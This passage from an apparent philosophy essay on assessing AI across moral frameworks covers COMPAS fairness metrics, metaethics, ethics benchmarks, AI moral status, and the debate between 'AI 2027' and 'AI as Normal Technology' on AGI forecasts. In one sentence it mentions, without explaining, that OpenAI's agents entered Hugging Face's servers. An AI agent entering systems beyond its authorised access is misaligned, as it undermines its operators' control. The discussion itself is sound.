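| Missed | 200 | 80 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Predictive value | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/200 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A. The designer could lower group A's false positive rate to 10%, but only by giving something up. If the program still flagged 60% of reoffenders, a flagged person would have an 86% chance of reoffending in group A and a 60% chance in group B. If that chance stayed at 60% in both groups, the program would miss 85% of the reoffenders in group A.

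In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rate over two years was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differed, equal predictive values for the two groups meant that at least one error rate had to differ between them.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

The theorem holds whatever anyone's values are. If two groups have different base rates and the program isn't perfect, its predictive values and both its error rates can't all be equal across the groups. Critics of ProPublica said it had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at the higher cut-off too.

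Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", so none of this proves that COMPAS was fair or unfair. Choosing which measure to use is an ethical judgement. A judge deciding how seriously to take a flag will care about predictive value, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend will care about the false positive rate, especially if a flag means a longer sentence. If the judge adds ten months for every flag, people in group A who would never have reoffended serve four extra months on average, and those in group B serve one extra month.

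Setting the cut-off also requires weighing harms. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Under the threshold formula, a ratio of 2.6 would justify flagging anyone with more than a 28% chance of reoffending, and a ratio of 15 would lower that threshold to 6%.

Some measures of fairness may still be better than others. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagined people in two rooms who each hold a biased coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. A program that predicts each toss from the label alone seems perfectly fair, but its error rates will usually differ between the rooms.

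This is a strong argument against treating the gap alone as proof of bias. It is less helpful with COMPAS, because we don't know a defendant's true chance of reoffending. The program works from police and court records, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates overstate the real difference. Critics can also say that the extra months in prison are unjust even if the predictions are accurate. The reasons people can give for or against a measure are moral ones.

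### Realism, constructivism and relativism

If people disagree about whether it was wrong to use COMPAS in sentencing, can one side be right regardless of anyone's framework? This is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what could make them true.

Moral realists think this claim is true or false regardless of what anyone believes or any society accepts. They can still hold that the right measure of fairness depends on the circumstances, though not on who is judging. For example, some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and a false alarm does much less harm there than in sentencing.

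Constructivists think moral truths are the outcome of a suitable procedure for reasoning or agreement. The best-known procedure comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Someone who might turn out to be a defendant from group A, a defendant from group B or the victim of a missed reoffender would have to take all three positions seriously. Constructivists who follow Kant think such a procedure would lead any rational being to the same principles, so the verdict on COMPAS wouldn't depend on culture. Those who follow Hume think the result depends on the values people bring to it, so people with different values could correctly reach different verdicts.

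Relativists accept from the start that ethical judgements depend on a moral theory or a culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* separates this metaethical claim from an empirical claim that often accompanies it, that moral disagreement is deep and widespread. Such disagreement could exist even if relativism were false, since people disagree about plenty of things that have a right answer.

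A relativist can still call some verdicts mistaken. If a court condemned COMPAS because of a counting error, it would be wrong by its own standards. The harder case is a state that uses facial recognition to find and jail members of a banned religion, with the approval of most of its citizens. Critics quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* object that, without a non-relative standard, people have no basis for criticising their own culture's conventions or for judging one society better than another. Most relativists reply that such criticism doesn't need a non-relative foundation. They can condemn the surveillance by their own standards and try to stop it. But they can't say that its supporters have missed a moral fact, and many people think a condemnation without that claim leaves out the most important thing wrong with the surveillance.

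### Moral truth and access to it

Even if there are moral truths, it may not be possible to reach them without a framework. *Against Coercion*, a 2026 paper on AI alignment, considers the hopeful idea that a sufficiently capable AI would discover objective moral values for itself. It compares this to mathematics, where it makes no difference whether a person or a machine proves a theorem. But the paper gives this idea only a decent chance of being right, because what the moral values are and how anyone discovers them remain open questions.

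Moral philosophy has nothing like the agreement found in mathematics, where people who speak different languages and dislike each other still agree on whether a proof is valid. The most common method in moral philosophy, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium, is to start with judgments about particular cases, look for principles that explain them, and revise whichever seems less secure when the two conflict. Two careful people who start from different judgments may well reach different conclusions.

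A realist can admit all this and still hold that there are moral truths to discover, just as astronomers learn about stars through telescopes that all distort a little. But a realist who sides with ProPublica has no more direct access to the truth about fairness than one who sides with Northpointe. Realism gives them both a reason to keep looking for a mistake when they disagree, but neither can tell from realism alone where the mistake is.

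Agreement across ethical traditions wouldn't settle whether moral facts exist independently of people. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) describes hypothetical AI systems that find moral patterns common to many traditions. A moral realist could take these patterns for moral facts, but they could also be regularities in what people have constructed. Since today's models learn from human writing, the second explanation would be hard to rule out.

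### Can a benchmark measure ethics?

A developer can publish its model's score on a mathematics test, and many would like to do the same for ethics. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that this is impossible. Their main argument goes roughly like this:

1. A benchmark needs right answers to compare a model's answers with.
2. For an ethics benchmark, the right answers would have to be moral facts.
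3. Philosophers dispute whether there are any moral facts, so researchers can't take them for granted.
4. In practice, researchers use a record of what some group of people said.
5. A high score therefore shows agreement with that group, and calling the model "ethical" hides whose values they measured.

Some tests also use moral dilemmas, which philosophers designed to have no agreed answer. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer developers to talk about values, because the word raises the question of whose values they are. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further, arguing that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that, rather than simply whether it is aligned.

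One objection is that a test can have right answers even if its subject doesn't exist. Unicorns don't exist, but researchers can still test whether software can tell pictures of them from pictures of zebras. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the unicorn test works because people agree on what a unicorn looks like, and that a test of moral conventions would measure only conventions.

Their reply suggests a better objection, which is that people also agree about some moral questions. If every reasonable framework condemns helping a man to poison his wife, a test made up of such cases has right answers whether or not moral realism is true. It could show that a model is unfit for use, although it couldn't show which of two decent models was more ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that no set of questions covers every rare situation a system will meet. The same is true of driving tests and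 medical exams. This means that a system could pass the test and still behave badly, but it doesn't make the test impossible.

Talking about values instead of ethics isn't neutral either. LaCroix and Luccioni describe values as "unambiguously relative", but a moral realist would say that some people's values are mistaken. LaCroix and Luccioni's proposal does help researchers label systems more honestly, because readers can check whether a system "agrees with most of the Americans we asked" but not whether it is "ethical".

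### Testing reasons instead of verdicts

The best reply to LaCroix and Luccioni is to assess a model's moral reasoning instead of its verdicts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model notices the morally relevant features of a case, gives them suitable weight, connects them to reasons, reaches a coherent judgment and recognises when it needs more information. Two people who disagree about euthanasia can agree that an answer is bad if it never mentions the patient's wishes.

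*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) uses a collection of dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written marking schemes, each listing 10 to 30 things that a good analysis should do. Three leading models scored between 68% and 72% when they wrote ordinary answers to 100 of these dilemmas. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write marking schemes instead, these covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. The models missed some of the philosophers' points, but raised more than twice as many that the philosophers had left out.

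This is good evidence that models can list the considerations philosophers think important. However, a small model with 8 billion parameters covered 86% of them, more than one of the three leading models did, so the task may be too easy to show much about moral skill. Another limitation is that an AI judge decided what counted as covered. And 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the project's rule that they should be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores on ordinary answers by an average of 18 points, even though the answers hadn't changed.

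Somebody also has to decide which considerations count. A marking scheme by Catholic theologians would probably overlap with one by utilitarians on lying and cruelty, but not on whether an embryo's life matters as much as its mother's. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) requires less agreement. It tests whether a model picks out the same moral features after a change to the story that "should not matter morally". Deciding which changes qualify still takes a moral judgment, but often an easy one. Hardly anyone thinks the thief's name affects whether a theft is acceptable. Changing a stranger in the story into the thief's brother would be a poor test, because many traditions hold that people owe more to their families and a strict utilitarian disagrees.

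A model could pass such tests by imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. The definition of competence is disputed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if only beings with motives, responsibility and concern for others can have moral competence, current models have none, however well they score.

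*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compares a model's answers with the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey, rather than giving the model a mark. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, an early Google model came closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam and was furthest from those in the Netherlands. Someone in the Netherlands and someone in Russia could both accept that result but disagree about whether the model needs fixing.

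### Do published principles agree?

The many statements of AI principles written by governments, companies and churches look alike. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of them. Transparency appeared in 73 and fairness or justice in 68, and avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy were also common. But no principle appeared in all 84, and many of the documents came from the United States and Britain. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI has much wider support. All 193 member states adopted it in 2021, and it says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

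Some people consider this agreement settled. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to AI scientists and others at the Vatican on October 30, Leo XIV (2026) said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that the world now needs institutions to put them into practice.

People can agree on an ethical principle and still disagree about what it means or when it applies. ProPublica and Northpointe both favoured fairness but disagreed about what it required. Jobin and her colleagues found that the AI ethics guidelines they reviewed differed substantially on what shared principles meant, why they mattered and whom they applied to. China is a member of UNESCO, whose recommendation on AI ethics opposes mass surveillance, and has one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras. Its officials might be ignoring a principle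 they accept, or they might not regard the cameras as "mass surveillance", which is a thick concept like "safe" or "harmful".

An assessor could test this by replacing the word with a specific case. For example, they could describe a camera system, including its error rate, who sees the footage and what happens to the people it identifies, and ask both sides whether it is acceptable. If both sides give the same verdict, the shared principle is helping to shape their judgements. If they don't, the assessor can change one detail at a time to see which details matter to each side.

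Holding the details of a case constant is important when comparing verdicts, because different verdicts don't always come from different values. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, notes that societies may apply the same value differently because their conditions differ. A country with few doctors may accept a diagnostic program that makes more mistakes than another country would tolerate, although both want to save patients. Wong also reports the relativists' reply that different conditions can't explain disputes over eating animals or the moral status of a foetus. People can agree on every biological fact about a foetus and still disagree about its moral status.

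Utilitarians, Kantians, Confucians and followers of the major religions agree that it is wrong for a chatbot to coach a child towards suicide or for a program to trick pensioners out of their savings. They still agree when the cases are described in more detail. Their different reasons make the agreement more impressive, because a flaw in one theory wouldn't undermine the judgements based on the others.

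### The Moral Machine

The largest study of how moral judgments about AI vary is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game about self-driving cars that cannot avoid an accident. As LaCroix and Luccioni describe it, players chose between two outcomes that could differ in nine ways, such as how many people would die, whether they were young or old, and whether they were crossing legally. The results, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, cover about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

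The three preferences that stood out worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength. The preference for saving the young was much weaker among players in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and stronger among those in a group of largely Latin American countries. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

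These results are weaker evidence for relativism than they might seem. The players chose to take part, and many were young, educated men. The game also forced them to choose between two sets of potential victims. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both sets equally in 2020, most people chose it when the victims differed in features such as sex or social status. Much of the apparent preference for one kind of person over another came from the design of the game.

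In another 2020 study, Awad's team asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about sacrificing one person to save five from a runaway trolley. In one version a bystander diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in another the bystander pushes someone off a footbridge to stop it. In every country, more people accepted diverting the trolley than pushing the person, but the share who accepted each act differed a lot between countries. Culture therefore seems to affect how readily people accept a sacrifice much more than which sacrifice they find worse.

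LaCroix and Luccioni make a more basic objection to using such data as a moral guide. The answers describe what people say they want a car to do, which doesn't establish what it ought to do. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving rejected any choice between victims by age or sex, and a worldwide preference for saving the young doesn't prove the commission wrong. By the same reasoning, variation between countries doesn't prove that there is no right answer. The data can show that verdicts differ between countries, which a manufacturer that sells the same car in Tokyo and Bogotá needs to know.

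### The moral status of AI

The harms discussed so far have all been to humans. It is harder to say whether an AI system could itself be a victim, because the frameworks disagree about whose interests an ethical assessment should include.

In the same October speech, Leo XIV said that machines are tools, not persons. He quoted his May encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which holds that AI systems have no experiences or body and "do not feel joy or pain". He warned that granting them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and could leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". The English wording comes from *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who heard the speech, fully endorses it, so its conclusions also appeal to someone whose arguments about AI draw on the study of minds.

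The secular case for AI welfare starts from the idea that suffering matters whoever suffers. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues make this case in a 2024 report, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They argue there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or capable of pursuing their own goals in a way that matters morally, though they don't claim that any existing system is conscious. They think companies should start assessing their systems and preparing policies for this possibility.

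This is an argument from inductive risk. Suppose someone thinks that neglecting a machine that can suffer would be 200 times as bad as wasting some care on one that can't. By the threshold formula, they should take precautions once the chance that the machine can suffer exceeds about 0.5%. Leo XIV worries about the opposite mistake, in which a company blames its product for harm and the public accepts the excuse.

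The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The law protects dogs from cruelty, but it holds the owner responsible if a dog bites a child. A law could protect AI systems in the same way and leave their makers fully responsible for what the systems do. The Pope's warning about responsibility is a good argument against making a chatbot a legal person, but not against sparing it pain if it can feel any.

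Researchers don't agree on what would count as evidence of whether it can, though the question sounds factual and Leo XIV states his answer as a fact. A model's reports of distress are weak evidence because it learned to talk about feelings from people who had them. People who think the right organisation of information is enough for consciousness will look for that organisation inside the model, while those who think consciousness needs a living body can give a machine a probability near zero without looking. Some neuroscientists with no religious motive hold views of the second kind. The two groups will interpret the same experiment differently, much as Ruth and Omar interpret a spotless safety record differently.

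People disagree about what gives a being moral status, so even complete knowledge of what a machine feels wouldn't settle whether it has that status. Utilitarians base moral status on the capacity to feel, while Kantians have usually based it on the capacity to reason about what one ought to do. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) suggests that for a machine, such reasoning might involve deriving moral principles for itself, intending to follow them, and revising them when they conflict. Lu argues that current language models can't do this, and leaves open whether a system that can would also need to be conscious to have moral status.

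Catholic teaching bases human dignity on being human, so newborns and patients in a coma have full dignity even though they cannot reason, and a machine would not have it, however well it reasoned. No experiment could show that this criterion, or the utilitarian one, is wrong.

Catholic and utilitarian judgements would still overlap if strong evidence appeared that AI systems suffer. The Catholic Catechism says that it is contrary to human dignity to make animals suffer needlessly, and a Catholic could extend that to machines without giving them rights. A utilitarian would also oppose needless cruelty, but would give a machine's pain the same weight as an equal amount of human pain. Both could support a ban on tormenting an AI for fun but disagree about whether a hospital may run a suffering AI to save patients.

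## Can people with different frameworks understand and correct each other?

A Catholic and a utilitarian who disagree about the moral status of machines can each describe the other's criterion and guess what the other will say about a new case. But some philosophers think frameworks can differ so much that even this becomes difficult, or that people who understand each other still can't resolve their disagreement by argument. If so, people who assess AI from different frameworks may be unable to correct one another's mistakes, however honest they are.

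### Kuhn on rival paradigms

The American historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn made the best-known case for this in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a set of theories, model solutions and standards that they take for granted. In a scientific revolution, they replace one paradigm with another. Kuhn called the old and new paradigms "incommensurable", a mathematical term for lengths that have no common measure.

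One reason is that words change meaning. Followers of Ptolemy used "planet" for bodies that wandered against the stars, so they counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth. Followers of Copernicus used it for bodies that went round the Sun. A Copernican who called the Earth a planet was therefore changing the concept as well as stating a new fact. Standards change too. Newton's critics wanted to know what caused gravity, but his successors learned to do physics without an answer.

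Kuhn denied that this made the choice between paradigms irrational. In a 1977 essay he listed five qualities that scientists on both sides want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. But scientists can weigh these qualities differently. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died, so an astronomer who cared most about accuracy had little reason to switch before then.

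Kuhn also narrowed his claim. By 1983 he thought that usually only a small group of connected terms resists translation, and that people can learn those terms much as they would learn a foreign language. Incommensurability in this sense makes understanding harder but doesn't prevent it.

### Fogelin on deep disagreement

Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot recommended a safe dose of a drug can settle the question by checking a pharmacists' handbook they both trust. The American philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that all argument depends on shared beliefs and shared ways of settling questions. He called a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between the principles that people would normally rely on to settle it. Whether a disagreement is deep does not depend on how heated it is.

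Fogelin's examples included the dispute over the moral status of a foetus, which can persist even when both sides agree completely about the biology. He concluded that argument can't resolve such a dispute because the conditions that make argument possible are missing. People may still be persuaded, but by something other than argument.

Richard Feldman, another American philosopher, replied in 2005 that argument can still lead to a reasonable result. If both sides discover that they can't support their starting points, each has a reason to suspend judgment. That advice suits a philosopher better than a regulator, who has to either allow a model's release or block it. It is also hard to tell whether a disagreement is deep. A dispute may last for decades because the two sides hold clashing principles, or because nobody has yet found the evidence that would settle it.

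### Carnap's two kinds of question

In a 1950 essay, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered a way to analyze such disputes by distinguishing questions asked inside a framework from questions about the framework itself. He used "framework" to mean a language with rules for using its terms and testing claims made in it. The rules of arithmetic settle whether there is a prime number greater than 100 (101 is one), but not whether numbers really exist. Carnap thought the second question had no true or false answer, and that people could only make a practical decision about whether it is useful to talk about numbers.

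The coal figures fit this pattern. Once people have chosen to measure deaths per miner, they can find the answer in the records, and the choice between measuring per miner and per ton depends on what they want the measure for. If all disputes between frameworks were like this, the two sides could stop asking who was right and ask which framework suited which purpose.

However, whether a framework will be useful is often a factual question, as Carnap acknowledged, and their existing frameworks may lead people to answer it differently. The American philosopher W. V. Quine also denied that the two kinds of question can be sharply separated, since scientists revise their concepts, like their theories, in response to evidence.

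This complicates the dispute about "superintelligence". Narayanan and Kapoor think the term confuses people, because nobody can rank minds on a single scale, and they prefer to discuss what AI can do and how much power people give it. The AI Futures Project replies that intelligence is like size. It may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is, and Mozart was clearly cleverer than a tree shrew. That is a good defence of the word, but whether anyone needs it depends on whether AI will ever surpass people by that much, which is the two sides' main disagreement.

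### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the idea that people could have completely different conceptual schemes, or ways of organising experience. In simplified form, the argument in his 1974 paper on the subject goes like this:

1. People who have a conceptual scheme can express it in a language.
2. If we can translate their language into ours, their scheme isn't completely different.
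3. A completely different scheme would therefore need a language that we couldn't translate at all.
4. To count someone's noises as a language, we need reason to think that they express beliefs, many of them true.
5. We can't make sense of that idea without some way of translating what the speaker says.
6. So the idea of a completely untranslatable scheme makes no sense.

Davidson also argued that translators have to be charitable. If a visitor points at a passing cat and says an unfamiliar word, we assume the visitor has noticed the cat. We couldn't work out what anybody meant, or identify a disagreement, without many assumptions of this kind. Two people can argue about whether an AI agent is dangerous only if they agree on a great deal about computers, people and harm.

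The fifth step is the weakest. Nagel objected that reality may include things we could never understand. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They couldn't follow our physics, but it would still describe the world they live in. This is a serious objection to Davidson's general conclusion, but it matters less for disputes between human assessors, who mostly share a language and can ask each other what they mean.

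Even if Davidson is right, people's frameworks can differ greatly on some topics. People may agree about cats and money but mean different things by "risk", "intelligence" or "person", and a policy may depend on those words. Davidson thought there was often no clear answer to whether two people had different concepts or different beliefs. His argument also doesn't show that people who understand each other will come to agree, since an atheist can explain Catholic teaching very well without believing it.

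### Gadamer on useful prejudice

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that prior assumptions make understanding possible. He called them prejudices, in the old sense of judgments that people make before they have examined everything. For example, someone who opens a letter from a stranger already expects it to make sense and to be about something. The reader comes to understand the letter by revising these expectations when a sentence doesn't fit, and so needs some expectations to begin with.

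Gadamer described a person's outlook as a horizon, which limits what they can see but moves as they do. When two people come to understand each other, their horizons merge into a wider one. Both have to accept that the other might be right about something, but neither has to give up their own view first.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that a shared outlook can hide an imbalance of power. If AI companies supply most of the vocabulary for discussing AI, regulators and companies may understand each other easily because the regulators have adopted the companies' assumptions. Gadamer also gave no general test for telling a helpful prejudice from a misleading one, although he thought the passage of time often separates them. Time is less help in assessing a model that a company is about to release than in interpreting an old text.

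### Does relativism apply to itself?

In the *Theaetetus*, Plato raised an early version of the best-known objection to relativism. If a relativist says that every claim is valid only within some framework, they also have to say whether this applies to their own claim.

Suppose a relativist says that every claim is valid only relative to a framework. If that statement is valid whatever framework anyone uses, then at least one claim isn't relative, which contradicts the statement. If it is valid only within the relativist's framework, an objectivist who rejects it may be correct by objectivist standards. The relativist can accept this without contradiction, but has given the objectivist no reason to change their mind.

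A relativist about assessments of AI can best answer the objection that relativism refutes itself by claiming only that all assessments of risk and ethics are relative to a framework. This claim doesn't call anything dangerous or wrong, so it isn't such an assessment and doesn't apply to itself.

The relativist then has to explain why the statement is exempt. One explanation is that assessments rest on rankings of harms, which differ between frameworks, while a claim about how assessments work doesn't need such a ranking. This is better than pointing to endless disagreement, because philosophers disagree endlessly about relativism too. It keeps the view from refuting itself, but it supports relativism only about the parts of an assessment that depend on those rankings. Whether OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers doesn't depend on how anyone ranks harms, and neither does whether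 a forecast comes true.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 two teams published very different accounts of the future of AI. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research. Through a process called recursive self-improvement, better AI does better research, which produces still better AI, so progress accelerates.

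The AI Futures Project expects the most important early users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, so slow-moving hospitals and law firms hardly matter to its forecast. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. Once they have a superintelligence, it could help remove other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

"AI as Normal Technology" starts from the history of inventions such as electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely improved productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after redesigning their buildings and reorganising their workers. Similarly, a program called AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads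 can kill people. In this account, AI does good or harm when people use it, and a laboratory breakthrough doesn't remove the obstacles to using it.

Both teams described their differences in terms similar to Kuhn's. The AI Futures Project called its biggest disagreement "paradigmatic", because it expects recursive self-improvement to overturn the other side's calculations about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they were stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and that such differences were "unlikely to be empirically resolved". In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explained that a worldview's assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence reinforce one another. They therefore think that a mixture of the two views could easily be inconsistent, and that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

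### Where they talked past each other

One exchange was about human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events. Scott Alexander, one of the other team's writers, answered that there was no reason evolution on the African savanna would have made people the best possible forecasters. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they read his reply several times and still couldn't work out where they agreed with him. They had meant people with training, data and computers, whose abilities grow as their tools improve.

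That is a real difference between concepts, but it took only a few sentences to explain, as Davidson would have expected. It also doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The AI Futures Project had noticed that the prediction included teams of people with simple tools. It also argued that forecasters had improved several times since 1980 and that there was no reason to think they had now reached the limit. Someone can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of human ability and still find this argument convincing.

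The two teams even disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI today. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI as Normal Technology cites a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used AI for help with a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as diffusion only when people use AI often for important work, not when they just have access to it. The teams could settle much of this disagreement by agreeing on a question and asking enough doctors.

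They come closest to a deep disagreement over "speculative" risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show it to be zero, and they count catastrophic misalignment as speculative but not nuclear war. As in their essay on risk probabilities, they also object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should act on their best guess, and compares waiting for more certainty with the early weeks of COVID-19, when some people dismissed pandemic warnings for resting on unproven assumptions.

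Argument was still possible at this point, although Fogelin might say otherwise. The AI Futures Project also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor take the erosion of social trust by AI seriously, although nobody has a precise model of that risk either. This objection applies Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard to them, so they can't dismiss it as a product of the other worldview. They could answer that governments can protect social trust without restricting anyone's freedom, but they would then be replying to an argument, which Fogelin thought deep disagreements make impossible.

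People can also correct part of a worldview from the inside. Narayanan and Kapoor write on AI as Normal Technology that they used to dismiss the feeling of being overwhelmed by AI as a cognitive bias. They now think there is good reason for it, because companies release new abilities to everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They still think real adoption is slow. This is close to what Gadamer described, since they revised an assumption when something didn't fit it but kept their framework.

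### The joint article

In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then wrote the first draft of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the teams published in Asterisk that November.

They began by defining "strong AGI", a term that had caused a lot of confusion. They used it for AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. With this definition, they could agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the results won't be normal at all if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

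Both claims are conditional, so the teams could accept them while disagreeing about whether strong AGI is coming soon. Their concepts of strong AGI also still differed somewhat. Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends on a system's environment as well as on the system, so no company could create it solely in a laboratory. "AI 2027" says automated research could lead to it quickly.

The Asterisk article lists eleven agreements, several of them about what people should do. Both teams think that AI shouldn't control nuclear weapons or other critical systems, and that governments should watch for companies making very rapid progress in secret. They also agree that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow human intentions. These agreements are strong evidence that the two sides can understand each other. They are weaker evidence that the sides can correct each other, because people can agree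 on a policy for different reasons.

### Their predictions in 2026

The teams expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, perhaps even on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028. AI is well on the way to doing so. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

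People with opposed frameworks can agree on a claim that turns out to be wrong. Another forecast that both teams shared was that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But in October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, that one of its models had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refuted a well-known hypothesis about how hard certain logic problems are. This is a result in mathematics, and sciences that need experiments may take longer, but neither team expected it so soon.

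The third case is harder to judge. The Asterisk article says that before strong AGI, automating part of AI research will speed up the whole "but not dramatically so", because some other part will hold it back. A year later METR investigated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that progress was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent it from accelerating further.

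The teams hadn't said what they meant by "dramatically". Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). By that definition, the shared expectation was wrong unless strong AGI already exists, which neither team believes.

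Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at getting someone to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's general view that human persuaders are already close to the limit, but it doesn't settle their specific prediction. They had said in advance that giving to charity was a poor test of it, because people often give willingly.

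### The November forecast

The forecast dates behind "AI 2027" have changed more than once. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that by the end of 2025 measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. The forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them only slightly earlier. METR's findings on Anthropic led to a much bigger change in November.

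| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo) and 2035 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its programmers | Median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
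| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |
| November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 (range across the authors) |

A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI has progressed about 1.7 times as fast as before, putting it five months ahead of their original scenario. Their forecast dates for the new milestones apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development.

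Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They published the failure and looked for its causes, so people who work within this framework can clearly correct themselves. But although they changed their dates in response to METR's evidence, it didn't challenge their main assumption. If anything, it made them more confident of it, and someone outside the framework may reasonably ask what evidence would have made them less confident.

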